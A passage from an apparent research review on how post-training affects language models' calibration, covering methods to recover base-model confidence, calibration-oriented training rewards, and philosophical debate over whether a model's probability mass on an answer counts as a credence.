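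This requires running a second model. The other version avoids that by working with the tuned model's final hidden state, the list of numbers from which its last layer computes the next-token probabilities. A linear map, $h \mapsto Wh + b$, converts this state into an estimate of the base model's hidden state for the same text. The base model's output layer then turns the estimate into probabilities. Tan and colleagues trained the map on up to 10,000 questions per set, without using the correct answers. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the calibration errors were:

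| Question set | Tuned model's own score | Base model's score | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.031 | 0.039 |
| Natural Questions | 0.453 | 0.246 | 0.249 |
| WebQuestions | 0.383 | 0.187 | 0.209 |
| SQuAD | 0.526 | 0.296 | 0.313 |

The linear map succeeds with only the tuned model's hidden state as input, so that state must still contain much of the information that determines the base model's probabilities, in a form the map can extract. Post-training seems to have changed how the model uses this information more than it erased it. The success of the base model's score is not evidence about the tuned model's weights, because the base model was never changed.

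The linear map seems to do more than lower confidence by a typical amount, as a temperature does. A correction of that kind should get worse on a new question set, as the fitted temperatures did, but when Tan and colleagues moved the map between question sets, its average error changed by less than 0.001. The map also worked after every stage of OLMo 2's post-training. On TriviaQA it reduced the error from 0.163 to 0.058 after SFT, from 0.196 to 0.027 after DPO and from 0.212 to 0.031 after RLVR.

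On Natural Questions, an error of about 0.25 remains. The map does almost as well there as the base model itself, so a more accurate map would barely help. The remaining error comes from the base model's score, which could be wrong for three reasons:

- Average token probability is not class mass. The later tokens of a name are easy to predict once the first is there, so the average makes the answer look safer than it is.
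- The base model is scoring another model's answer. The theory of semantic calibration covers the base model's own most probable answer, and its probabilities for other answers can be wrong even if that one is calibrated.
- The base model may be poorly calibrated on these questions by any measure.

Researchers could separate these causes by using the base model's class mass for the tuned model's answer as the confidence. They could then compare the calibration error on questions where that answer is also the base model's most probable answer with the error on the other questions.

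### Asking for the distribution

A model that has lost variety in its answers may still be able to describe what the variety should be. Jang and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o on their task of sampling from a stated distribution. They used eight prompts to request one draw at a time, including some that gave examples, pointed out the model's bias or had it reason step by step. The average distance from the target ranged from 0.43 to 0.52 across these prompts. They used two other prompts to request the whole distribution in one reply, either as a list of example draws or as probabilities, and the distance was 0.03 for both.

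The prompt already contained the right numbers, so the model could describe the distribution by copying them. The small distance therefore shows that the model interpreted the instruction correctly, which rules out misunderstanding as the cause of the sampling failure. It doesn't show that the model had kept any uncertainty of its own. Swapping the probabilities of two options also moved the model's single answer from one to the other, so its answer depended on the distribution even though it didn't sample from it.

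Survey questions are a stronger test because the prompt doesn't contain the answer. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o estimate how the public had answered 100 poll questions from the US-based Pew Research Center. When GPT-4o answered each question as 100 different people, each with a stated age, sex, race, education, income and party, the distance from the real results was 0.46. The distance was 0.22 when it estimated the distribution of answers directly.

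The simulated people varied too little. In a separate test, 57 percent of the combinations of person and question produced the same reply in all 50 calls. Using the characteristics of actual respondents did not help (0.48). Even on the 25 questions where the direct estimates were worst, they were closer to the real results (0.34) than the simulated replies were (0.49).

So the tuned model still has some information about how opinions are distributed, and can state it even though its samples don't reflect it. But the size of the advantage overstates how much information the model has. Jang and colleagues point out that almost any added spread brings a collapsed set of replies closer to the real results. Just varying the wording, the order of the options and the position of the personal description reduced the distance from 0.46 to 0.36.

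Describing public opinion also differs from expressing a model's uncertainty about a fact. A model can learn from text what share of Americans agree with a statement and report it, but nobody publishes the share of the model's own samples that name a particular city. For factual questions, the counterpart of describing a distribution is stating a confidence. In the comparison of five commercial models described earlier, stated confidence was usually less well calibrated than the frequency of the top answer.

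### Training the model to sample again

Further training can restore some of the ability to sample. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) asked 12 post-trained models for one random number from a named distribution. In one version of their training, they trained a LoRA adapter with ordinary next-token log loss on numbers drawn from the right distribution. In the other, they gave the model the correct probabilities for each next token. Both versions reduced the sampling error by a median factor of two to four on kinds of distribution not included in the training.

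Baldelli and colleagues use "calibration" to mean agreement with a requested distribution, so they did not test whether the calibration of models' confidence in facts can be recovered. But they showed that training a small set of added weights can undo much of the sampling failure, and that log loss works for this when the training answers have the right variety. The training sometimes made the models worse at other tasks, especially arithmetic.

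### A reward for agreement among right answers

Yu and colleagues train the answer distribution itself, using questions with known answers. Their method samples eight answers to each question and adds a second reward to the usual one for correctness. A right answer earns more if many of the other seven agree with it, and a wrong answer earns more if many of them disagree with it:

$$r_j = Q_j + \lambda \bigl[\, Q_j\, \hat p_j + (1 - Q_j)(1 - \hat p_j) \,\bigr]$$

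Here $Q_j$ is 1 if answer $j$ is right and 0 otherwise, $\hat p_j$ is the share of the other answers that mean the same, and $\lambda$ rises from 0.8 to 1.2 during training. Suppose three of the eight answers are right, four make the same mistake and one makes a different one. With $\lambda = 1$, each right answer earns 1.29, each of the four answers with the shared mistake earns 0.57, and the remaining wrong answer earns 1.

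The correctness reward is essential. If one answer is right and seven others are wrong in different ways, the second reward gives 0 to the right answer and 1 to each wrong one. When Yu and colleagues trained Llama with only the second reward, its accuracy on HotpotQA fell to about 0.03.

Averaged over HotpotQA, the training set, and three other question sets, the results were:

| Instruct model | Error before | Error, RLVR | Error, both rewards | Accuracy before | Accuracy, RLVR | Accuracy, both rewards |
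|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.173 | 0.186 | 0.108 | 0.416 | 0.449 | 0.430 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.259 | 0.258 | 0.111 | 0.332 | 0.338 | 0.329 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.206 | 0.130 | 0.429 | 0.443 | 0.443 |

The combined reward lowered average accuracy by at most 0.02 compared with RLVR. The difference was larger for Llama on HotpotQA, where accuracy rose from 0.188 to 0.270 with the combined reward and to 0.308 with RLVR. AUROC also improved in all three models, for example from 0.747 to 0.834 in Llama. Confidence in these tests is the entropy score $\exp(-H)$, but four other ways of calculating it from the same samples gave similar improvements.

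The models also improved on the three question sets they had not trained on, so they must have some general information about which questions they are likely to get wrong. The experiment can't show whether this information survived from pretraining or came from the new training.

Despite these results, the reward is not highest for a calibrated model. Suppose a model can't tell a group of questions apart, gives answer $k$ a mass of $\pi_k$ on each of them, and that answer is right on a share $a_k$ of them. With $\lambda = 1$, the expected reward is

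$$1 + \sum_k (2a_k - 1)\, \pi_k^2$$

If one answer is right on more than half of the questions, the reward is highest when that answer has all the mass, so an answer that is right 60 percent of the time would have a confidence of 1. If no answer is right that often, every term in the sum is negative, and the reward rises as the model spreads its mass over more answers. The reward therefore raises confidence where the model is usually right and lowers it where the model is usually wrong. This improves discrimination and lowers the calibration error of models that start out confident in many wrong answers, but it would probably harm the calibration of a base model that correctly gives an answer a mass of 0.60.

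### Rewards for an accurate report

Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), a method by Damani and colleagues, trains a model to state its confidence after its answer. As Puri and colleagues describe it, the reward for an answer with a stated confidence of $s$ is

$$r = Q - (s - Q)^2$$

where $Q$ is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a proper loss. If an answer is right with probability $a$, the best confidence to state is exactly $a$, and the expected reward is then $a^2$.

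A model can earn the highest reward and still have badly calibrated class masses. Take two answers that are right on 60 and 40 percent of a group of questions that the model can't tell apart. With the best stated confidences, the first earns 0.36 on average and the second 0.16. If the model gives the first answer with probability $q$, its expected reward is

$$0.36\,q + 0.16\,(1 - q) = 0.16 + 0.20\,q$$

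which is highest at $q = 1$. The model then always gives the first answer and always states a confidence of 0.60. The statement is calibrated, but the class mass is 1. The proper loss applies to the number the model states, while the choice of answer still follows a reward that favours collapse.

In Yu and colleagues' tests, RLCR lowered the average calibration error of all three models to between 0.163 and 0.199, but it also lowered their AUROC. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged RLCR because its training prompts included supporting paragraphs and the test prompts did not.

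Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, trace some of RLCR's difficulties to sampling the confidence as text. A model that states 0.50 half the time and 0.70 the other half has an expected squared loss 0.01 higher than one that always states their average, 0.60. In practice, trained models also use only a few different numbers, so right and wrong answers often have the same stated confidence. Fan and colleagues reserve two tokens, one for high and one for low confidence, and use the relative probability of the first as the confidence:

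$$c = \frac{p(\text{high})}{p(\text{high}) + p(\text{low})}$$

The number $c$ can take any value between 0 and 1, and training can adjust it directly through a squared loss. The reported accuracy and calibration are better than RLCR's on mathematics and code. But $c$ is still a separate report about an answer, so its calibration doesn't imply that the frequencies of answers across repeated samples would be calibrated.

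Puri and colleagues extend RLCR from one answer to several. Their model reasons once, then writes three different answers with a confidence for each, such as tuberculosis at 0.40, pneumonia at 0.30 and bronchitis at 0.30. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average squared error of the three confidences. On the medical task, each set contained an average of 0.77 correct diagnoses, compared with 0.65 for three separate samples from a model trained with ordinary RLCR. But the first diagnosis was correct only 43 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for a single answer from the RLCR model. On questions with missing information and on programming tasks, both the number of correct answers per set and the accuracy of the first answer improved.

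Puri and colleagues also found better calibration for whole sets of answers. Their method makes the alternatives visible again, but as a written description of a distribution. The model could write the same three diagnoses with the same confidences every time. That response would then have a class mass of 1, even if all three confidences were accurate.

A more direct way to restore calibrated class masses would be to train with log loss again. Researchers could take a model that DPO or RLVR has made overconfident and train it this way for one pass on a large, varied set of questions with reference answers. They would then sample short answers to other questions at temperature 1 and compare the class masses with those of the base model. If the theory of semantic calibration is right, calibration should return wherever the model can predict its own answer from the question.

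## Whether probability mass on an answer is a credence

Researchers often call the probability that a model gives to an answer its confidence, as if the model believed the answer to that degree. Suppose a base model names Canberra as the capital of Australia in 60 percent of its samples. The model might be 60 percent sure of that answer, or the number might only describe its output. If tuning then raises the figure to 95 percent, either the model has become surer or only its way of answering has changed.

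### What a credence does

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition. Philosophers generally expect it to do four things, although real people manage them only roughly:

- It attaches to a proposition, so wording makes no difference. A person who is 60 percent sure that Canberra is the capital is equally sure of it in English and in French.
- It guides action, together with what the person wants. A credence of 0.30 in rain is reason enough to carry an umbrella for someone who hates getting wet.
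- It responds to evidence, such as a map of Australia.
- It fits with other credences. Credences in rain and in no rain should add up to 1, for example.

*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) gives a standard definition of a person's probability in terms of bets. Their probability for an event is $\pi$ if they regard as fair a small bet that returns $c\,(A - \pi)$, where $A$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the stake $c$ can be positive or negative. With $\pi = 0.60$ and $c = 10$, they win 4 if the event happens and lose 6 if it doesn't. A person is coherent if they never regard as fair a combination of bets that is certain to lose. Someone with credences of 0.60 in rain and 0.50 in no rain would pay 1.10 for two tickets, one that pays 1 if it rains and one that pays 1 if it doesn't, and would lose 0.10 whether or not it rains.

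On this view, a credence summarizes choices. Many philosophers instead take it to be a real mental state that helps cause those choices. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) argues that researchers who attribute credences to language models must mean the mental state, because they hope to learn how the models work and their evidence rarely consists of choices.

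### Calibration without belief, and belief without calibration

A forecaster can be calibrated without believing anything. Dawid's example is a forecaster who states the long-run frequency of rain every day. Van Fraassen (1983), in *Calibration*, proves more generally that a forecaster is perfectly calibrated if they sort days into classes and state the true frequency of rain in each day's class. Suppose that only overcast winter days and humid summer days get a forecast of 0.30. It rains on 30 percent of the days in each class, so it also rains on 30 percent of the two classes combined. A program could make either kind of forecast by looking up frequencies in a table.

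Calibrated forecasts can even contradict each other. In another of van Fraassen's examples, a forecaster gives the same three probabilities on each of 100 days: 0.30 for rain, 0.50 for rain or snow, and 0.30 for rain, snow or hail. It never rains, it snows on 50 days, and it hails on ten others. The 200 forecasts of 0.30 come true 60 times and the 100 forecasts of 0.50 come true 50 times, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. Yet the forecaster considers rain, snow or hail less likely than rain or snow, which cannot be true.

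A coherent believer can also be badly calibrated. Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast must be certain of being calibrated in the long run. He adds that real forecasts are rarely calibrated, so this certainty is often misplaced. Oakes (1985) proved that no prior beliefs can guarantee calibration for every possible sequence of outcomes. For any fixed rule for forecasting rain, there is a possible sequence of days on which it rains whenever the forecast probability is 0.50 or less and stays dry whenever it is higher.

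Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, found that a coherent believer always expects to be calibrated when given feedback, but without feedback expects it only under a further condition. Suppose a student who gets no feedback has learned 1,000 answers from one book and thinks there is a 70 percent chance that all of them are right and a 30 percent chance that all are wrong. The student's credence in each answer is 0.70, which is coherent, but the accuracy will be either 100 percent or 0. A language model taking a test also gets no feedback, since it doesn't learn its results between questions.

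Calibration is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for having credences. It also concerns many opinions at once. *The calibration question* (1984) treats it as a property of a person's entire body of opinion, not of their opinion about a particular event, so good calibration over thousands of questions can't show that a model has a credence of 0.60 about Canberra.

### From repeated answers to a credence

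Keeling and Street defend three claims about model credences, the first being that researchers generally mean it literally when they attribute confidence to a model. The confidence they attribute is in claims about the world, not only in which token comes next. Many researchers also want models to be honest about their own confidence, which makes sense only if that confidence is more than a useful number.

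Some studies of calibration do not need to assume that probability mass on an answer is a credence. Nakkiran and colleagues describe semantic calibration as based on sampling and as one way to measure how close a model's distribution is to that of its pretraining text, so their results would stand even if no model had credences.

Keeling and Street's second claim is that model credences plausibly exist, although the evidence is inconclusive. Degrees of confidence might explain how a model navigates a simulated environment using text commands, but so might statistical patterns in language. Probes can use a model's internal states to predict, better than chance, whether a statement is true, but Keeling and Street point out that this would also be possible if the model had desires whose strength happened to correlate with the truth. Even if the internal states were belief-like, they might not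 come in degrees.

Keeling and Street's third claim is that current methods may not measure credences even if models have them. Answer frequencies depend on the sampling temperature and on any rule that excludes unlikely tokens. The user chooses both, while a credence should depend only on the model and its input. They suggest sampling at temperature 1 with no tokens excluded, because these settings reproduce the distribution the model learned.

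This removes the distortion, but they still know of no mechanism that would make answer frequencies reflect credences. In people, the two usually differ. Someone who is 60 percent sure that the capital of Australia is Canberra, and is asked to name it 50 times, will probably say "Canberra" every time, not 30 times. We would need a reason to expect a model to behave differently.

### What the training loss contributes

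Part of the reason is that log loss, unlike a reward for right answers, gives a model an incentive to vary its answers in proportion to its uncertainty, which a person in conversation doesn't do.

But the equivalence theorem applies to all questions with the same confidence taken together, not to each one separately. As in the earlier example of geography and history, a model with a confidence of 0.70 can be calibrated when it is right on 90 percent of half the questions and 50 percent of the other half. If the model has internal information that distinguishes the two halves, the probability mass misrepresents that information on every question.

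Training discourages a model from leaving relevant information out of its probabilities, because using that information would lower the loss. If pretraining has already made every improvement that is easy to learn, as Nakkiran and colleagues assume, the probability mass on an answer should reflect any information about the question that the model can easily use. Calibration alone doesn't guarantee this for individual questions. However, the assumption is unproved, and the argument doesn't cover information that the model has stored but can't easily use.

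The argument also links probability mass to information, but Keeling and Street ask for a link to credence. Using information isn't enough for credence, since a program that looks up weather frequencies does that too. The theory requires only that the model can predict its own answer, not that it has a view on whether the answer is true.

### Credence as readiness to agree

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, define credence directly from a model's output probabilities. They consider how the model would continue the question "Is it the case that $p$?" and add up the probabilities of all replies that agree, $as(p)$, and of all that disagree, $ds(p)$. The credence is

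$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

If a model gives 0.45 to "yes", "indeed" and similar replies, 0.15 to "no" and its equivalents, and 0.40 to everything else, its credence is 0.75.

Like class mass, this number combines different wordings of the same answer. But it comes from a different question, so the two can differ. A model might name Canberra in 60 percent of its samples but have a credence of 0.75 by this formula when the prompt proposes Canberra. If both numbers measured the same credence, they would have to agree.

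Keeling and Street reject this kind of formula because it ignores replies such as "probably" and "perhaps", which also express a view. It is unclear how to combine a 70 percent probability of "yes" with a 12 percent probability of "probably". Hofweber and colleagues leave such replies out because they want to test whether a model's expressions of doubt match its credence, and the test would be circular if those expressions helped to define the credence. This is a good reason to exclude them from the definition, but it doesn't show that the remaining probabilities measure strength of belief.

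The definition also covers only what Hofweber and colleagues call revealed belief. It would give the wrong credence for a model that can lie.

### How well the base model's mass fits the role

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for a belief-like representation: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) explains that the representation should track the truth, be logically consistent, be readable by the same method across different topics, and guide the model's output.

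Herrmann and Levinstein argue that none of their four criteria for attributing belief to a model is enough on its own, and current methods don't meet all four. Millière and Buckner describe probes that seemed to detect whether a model represented statements as true, but did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements. The probes had apparently learned to detect something that only correlated with truth.

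The base model's class mass does well on accuracy for short, direct answers. It is also fairly uniform, since the same sampling method works for trivia and mathematics. Grouping answers by meaning removes the effect of phrasing, as a credence in a proposition requires. A small adapter can also learn to output the distribution of answers before the model has written any of them, so the mass is more than a statistic that researchers compute afterwards.

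However, a model's ability to predict its answers doesn't make them beliefs. It might predict equally well that 60 percent of its answers will begin with the letter C, but this would not be a belief about Australia. A base model's answers are also only partly independent of wording, since rewording a question changes them by more than chance. Keeling and Street object that any rule based on a single prompt arbitrarily favours one wording.

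Coherence is largely untested. The masses for one question add up to 1 by construction, but nothing guarantees that they agree with the masses for related questions. Researchers could ask a base model what year a person died, add up the mass on years before 1900, and compare it with the probability of "yes" when they ask whether the person died before 1900.

Hofweber and colleagues expect failures here, because the training text contradicts itself. A base model might have credences above 0.50 in both a claim and its negation. This is always a mistake for anyone who aims at the truth. If both credences are 0.60, the squared errors add up to 0.52 whether or not the claim is true, while two credences of 0.50 would give 0.50. But Hofweber and colleagues argue that this criticism doesn't apply to a base model, because its task is to match the text.

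Base models respond to something like evidence. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) cites experiments in which GPT-2 learned from examples in its prompt much as a Bayesian would. Hofweber and colleagues are more doubtful, since it is unclear what would count as evidence for a system without perception. A prompt can also change the probability mass on an answer without giving evidence for it. The opening of a novel in which Sydney is the capital of Australia would make "Sydney" more likely, although it gives no reason to believe that Sydney is the real capital.

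The criterion of use is the hardest to meet. Class mass summarises a model's output, so it can't guide that output. At most it measures an internal state that does. The adapter experiments show that information about the upcoming answer is available inside the model, but not that the model relies on it for anything else, such as deciding whether to hedge.

### Text, truth and slips

Hofweber and colleagues think that pretraining alone doesn't produce beliefs, even if the model represents the world. A false belief is defective because it is false, but there is nothing wrong with imagining something false. In pretraining, the only standard for a model's internal states is how well they help to predict text. A simple but false picture of the world that predicted text better than a true one would meet that standard, so it would not be defective in the way a false belief is.

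Others reply that a model may need to track the truth to predict text. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that some grasp of physics would help a model predict a physics textbook. Millière and Buckner call it the "redescription fallacy" to infer from a model's training on token prediction that it can do nothing else. These replies support the view that base models represent the world, but they don't show that the probability mass on an answer measures what the model represents as true.

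The mass could instead be a credence that the text continues with an answer meaning "Canberra". Where writers are usually right, this credence would be almost equal to a credence that Canberra is Australia's capital, so a calibration test can't distinguish them. On questions about common misconceptions, a model might put most of its mass on a false answer, but even that would not show which credence the mass is, because the model might believe the misconception, as people do.

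A better test would ask what determines a person's character and attribute the reply to either an astrologer or a psychologist. A credence about character should be the same for both writers. But a base model that predicts text well has to change its answer to suit the writer, so its probability mass is a credence about the text, if it is a credence at all. That mass can stand in for a credence about the world only when the prompt calls for true answers, as the prompts in the calibration experiments do by giving five correct examples.

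Semantic calibration covers only the most probable class of answers, so it gives no reason to treat the probability mass on any other answer as a credence.

The other objection is that when a model answers after a chain of thought, the probability mass on an answer also reflects mistakes in the reasoning. A student who makes an arithmetic error in 40 percent of attempts at a problem does not have a credence of 0.60 in the right answer.

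### Three readings of the change after tuning

Suppose that a base model gives an answer a mass of 0.60 and a tuned version gives it 0.95, although neither is right more than 60 percent of the time on such questions. There are three ways to interpret the change:

- **Changed credence:** The mass was a credence before tuning and still is. The model has become surer without good reason.
- **Surviving credence:** The model still has a credence of 0.60, but its samples no longer express it. It now gives its best guess nearly every time, as a person would.
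- **No credence:** Neither mass was ever a credence, so the change reveals nothing about belief. The tuned model may or may not have credences of some other kind.

The readings lead to different predictions. The last row of the table is about a bet that wins 1 if the answer is right and loses 3 if it is wrong. The bet is worth taking only if one's credence in the answer is above 0.75.

| | Changed credence | Surviving credence | No credence |
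|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring the answer with the base model | Gives the credence of a different believer | Gives the tuned model's own credence | Is only a statistical correction |
| Probabilities the tuned model describes or states | Near 0.95 | Near 0.60 | Need not match either mass |
| The bet | Accepts | Declines | Doesn't depend on either mass |

Base-model scoring improves calibration under all three readings, so its success alone doesn't show which is correct. Tan and colleagues' linear map is more informative because it recovers much of the base model's score from the tuned model's hidden state, as one would expect if the credence survived. But Hofweber and colleagues distinguish between having knowledge and carrying information. Snow with animal tracks in it, for example, carries information about wildlife without having any knowledge. The recovered score might similarly be information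 that the tuned model carries but no longer uses.

Millière and Buckner describe how to test whether a model uses a piece of information by changing it inside the model and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. Here, researchers would alter the hidden state so that the map outputs 0.90 instead of 0.60. If the model then stated a higher confidence and accepted riskier bets, the surviving number would be functioning as a credence.

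Evidence from distributions that models describe is mixed. GPT-4o's samples did not reflect all the information it had about public opinion. But on factual questions, the stated confidence of commercial models was usually less well calibrated than their answer frequencies, which is evidence against the models having a well-calibrated credence that they can report. Preference training may also have distorted the reports, since reward models give higher scores to high stated confidence.

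### One number behind many decisions

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about action. Smolin and Wilder tested whether a single number, interpreted as a degree of belief, could predict a model's responses to many different prompts about the same case. They used 500 cases for each of three questions: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment had the higher average result.

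For each case, they collected 16 responses at temperature 1. Three were judgements of probability, one given as a number and two as choices among five categories. The other 13 were decisions. Twelve of these were answers to four decision problems, each posed in three equivalent forms. For example, the model might be told to act if the probability is above 20 percent, offered a bet that wins 4 points or loses 1, or told that missing a case is four times as bad as a false alarm. A model that has a stable degree of belief and follows the instructions should make the same choice in all three forms.

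Smolin and Wilder then fitted a statistical model in which a hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1 determines the chance of each response. For a decision $j$, the probability of acting is given by

$$\operatorname{logit} \Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \operatorname{logit}(z)$$

where $\operatorname{logit}(z) = \ln\frac{z}{1-z}$, $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ together set the level of belief at which the model becomes more likely than not to act, and $\beta_j$ is positive and sets how sharply its behaviour changes there.

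For the most capable models, probability judgements and decisions predicted each other well. The predictions ranked 80 to 95 percent of pairs of cases correctly, and they stayed accurate for a form of decision and a subject that Smolin and Wilder had left out when fitting the statistical model. Adding a second hidden number to the statistical model did not detectably improve the predictions. Weaker models were less predictable and often behaved differently when the same problem appeared as a bet. This difference largely disappeared in the strongest models.

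In the best models, one stated probability recovered over 90 percent of the above-chance predictive performance of $z$ inferred from all the other responses. For example, if $z$ ranks 90 percent of pairs correctly, the stated probability ranks 87 percent correctly, and chance is 50 percent, the share recovered is 0.37/0.40, or about 93 percent.

The results also show why answer frequencies can be a poor measure of belief. Suppose $z$ is 0.70, $\alpha_j$ is 0 and the model must choose between "yes" and "no". With $\beta_j = 1$, it chooses "yes" 70 percent of the time, so the frequency equals the belief. With $\beta_j = 5$, it chooses "yes" almost 99 percent of the time, although the belief is the same. Smolin and Wilder found that stronger models came closer to acting on a sharp threshold, and a model that does so can give the same answer nearly every time despite considerable doubt.

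This weakens the changed-credence reading, which treats the tuned model's mass as its credence. It doesn't establish that the base model's credence survived tuning, because Smolin and Wilder didn't measure class mass on factual questions or compare the same model before and after tuning. Post-training might have produced the tuned models' degrees of belief, unrelated to any earlier mass.

Whether $z$ is a belief depends on what beliefs are. According to interpretationism, which Goldstein and Levinstein discuss, a system has beliefs if they are the best explanation of sufficiently complex behaviour. Smolin and Wilder's results are good evidence by that standard. Representationalists also require an internal state with the right content and role, which Smolin and Wilder did not look for. A program that calculated a patient's risk and compared it with a threshold would also do well on the kidney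 questions. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

The missing experiment would apply their method to trivia questions where a base model and its tuned version put very different probability mass on the same answer. Researchers would offer the tuned model bets at many odds, infer $z$ from its choices, and compare it with both masses. A value near the tuned model's mass would support the view that tuning changed the credence, while a value near the base model's mass would support the view that the credence survived. If $z$ matched neither, the mass was probably not a credence in either model.

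### Whose credence it would be

Hofweber and colleagues deny that base models generally have beliefs, but think that models tuned for truthfulness might, because tuning can give internal states the function of being true. A calibration test might suggest attributing beliefs to base models instead, since the probability mass on an answer is best calibrated there and tuning can make answers overconfident. Their view is consistent with these calibration results because a model can have beliefs and still be badly calibrated.

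Some kinds of post-training have this effect more than others. Hofweber and colleagues concede that human feedback may reward what raters think is true instead of what is true. RLVR seems to tie the reward more closely to truth, because a checker compares the answer with a correct one, but the reward also pushes the model towards a single answer. Hofweber and colleagues also suggest that training on text selected for its truth might be enough to produce beliefs. Instruction tuning on such text would combine a standard of truth with log loss. If their account is right, a model trained this way is the best candidate for having probability mass that is both calibrated and a credence.

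It is also unclear whether a belief would belong to a model or to one conversation. Goldstein and Levinstein think that perhaps the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs is that their behaviour is unstable across prompts. One response they discuss is that each session produces a separate agent with its own beliefs.

Smolin and Wilder tested this with two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. They had each model reason about a case several times, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. Differences between the pieces of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the probabilities for a given case. Responses after one piece of reasoning helped to predict responses after another, but usually less well than responses that shared the same reasoning. Beliefs in this sense depend partly on the model and partly on the individual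 run.

How to interpret class mass depends on whether the model reasons before answering. When it answers directly, all 50 samples start from the same internal state, so their distribution could express a single believer's credence. When it reasons first, each sample follows different written reasoning, and the model may be nearly certain of its answer in each one. A class mass of 0.60 is then more like a poll result than one believer's partial confidence.
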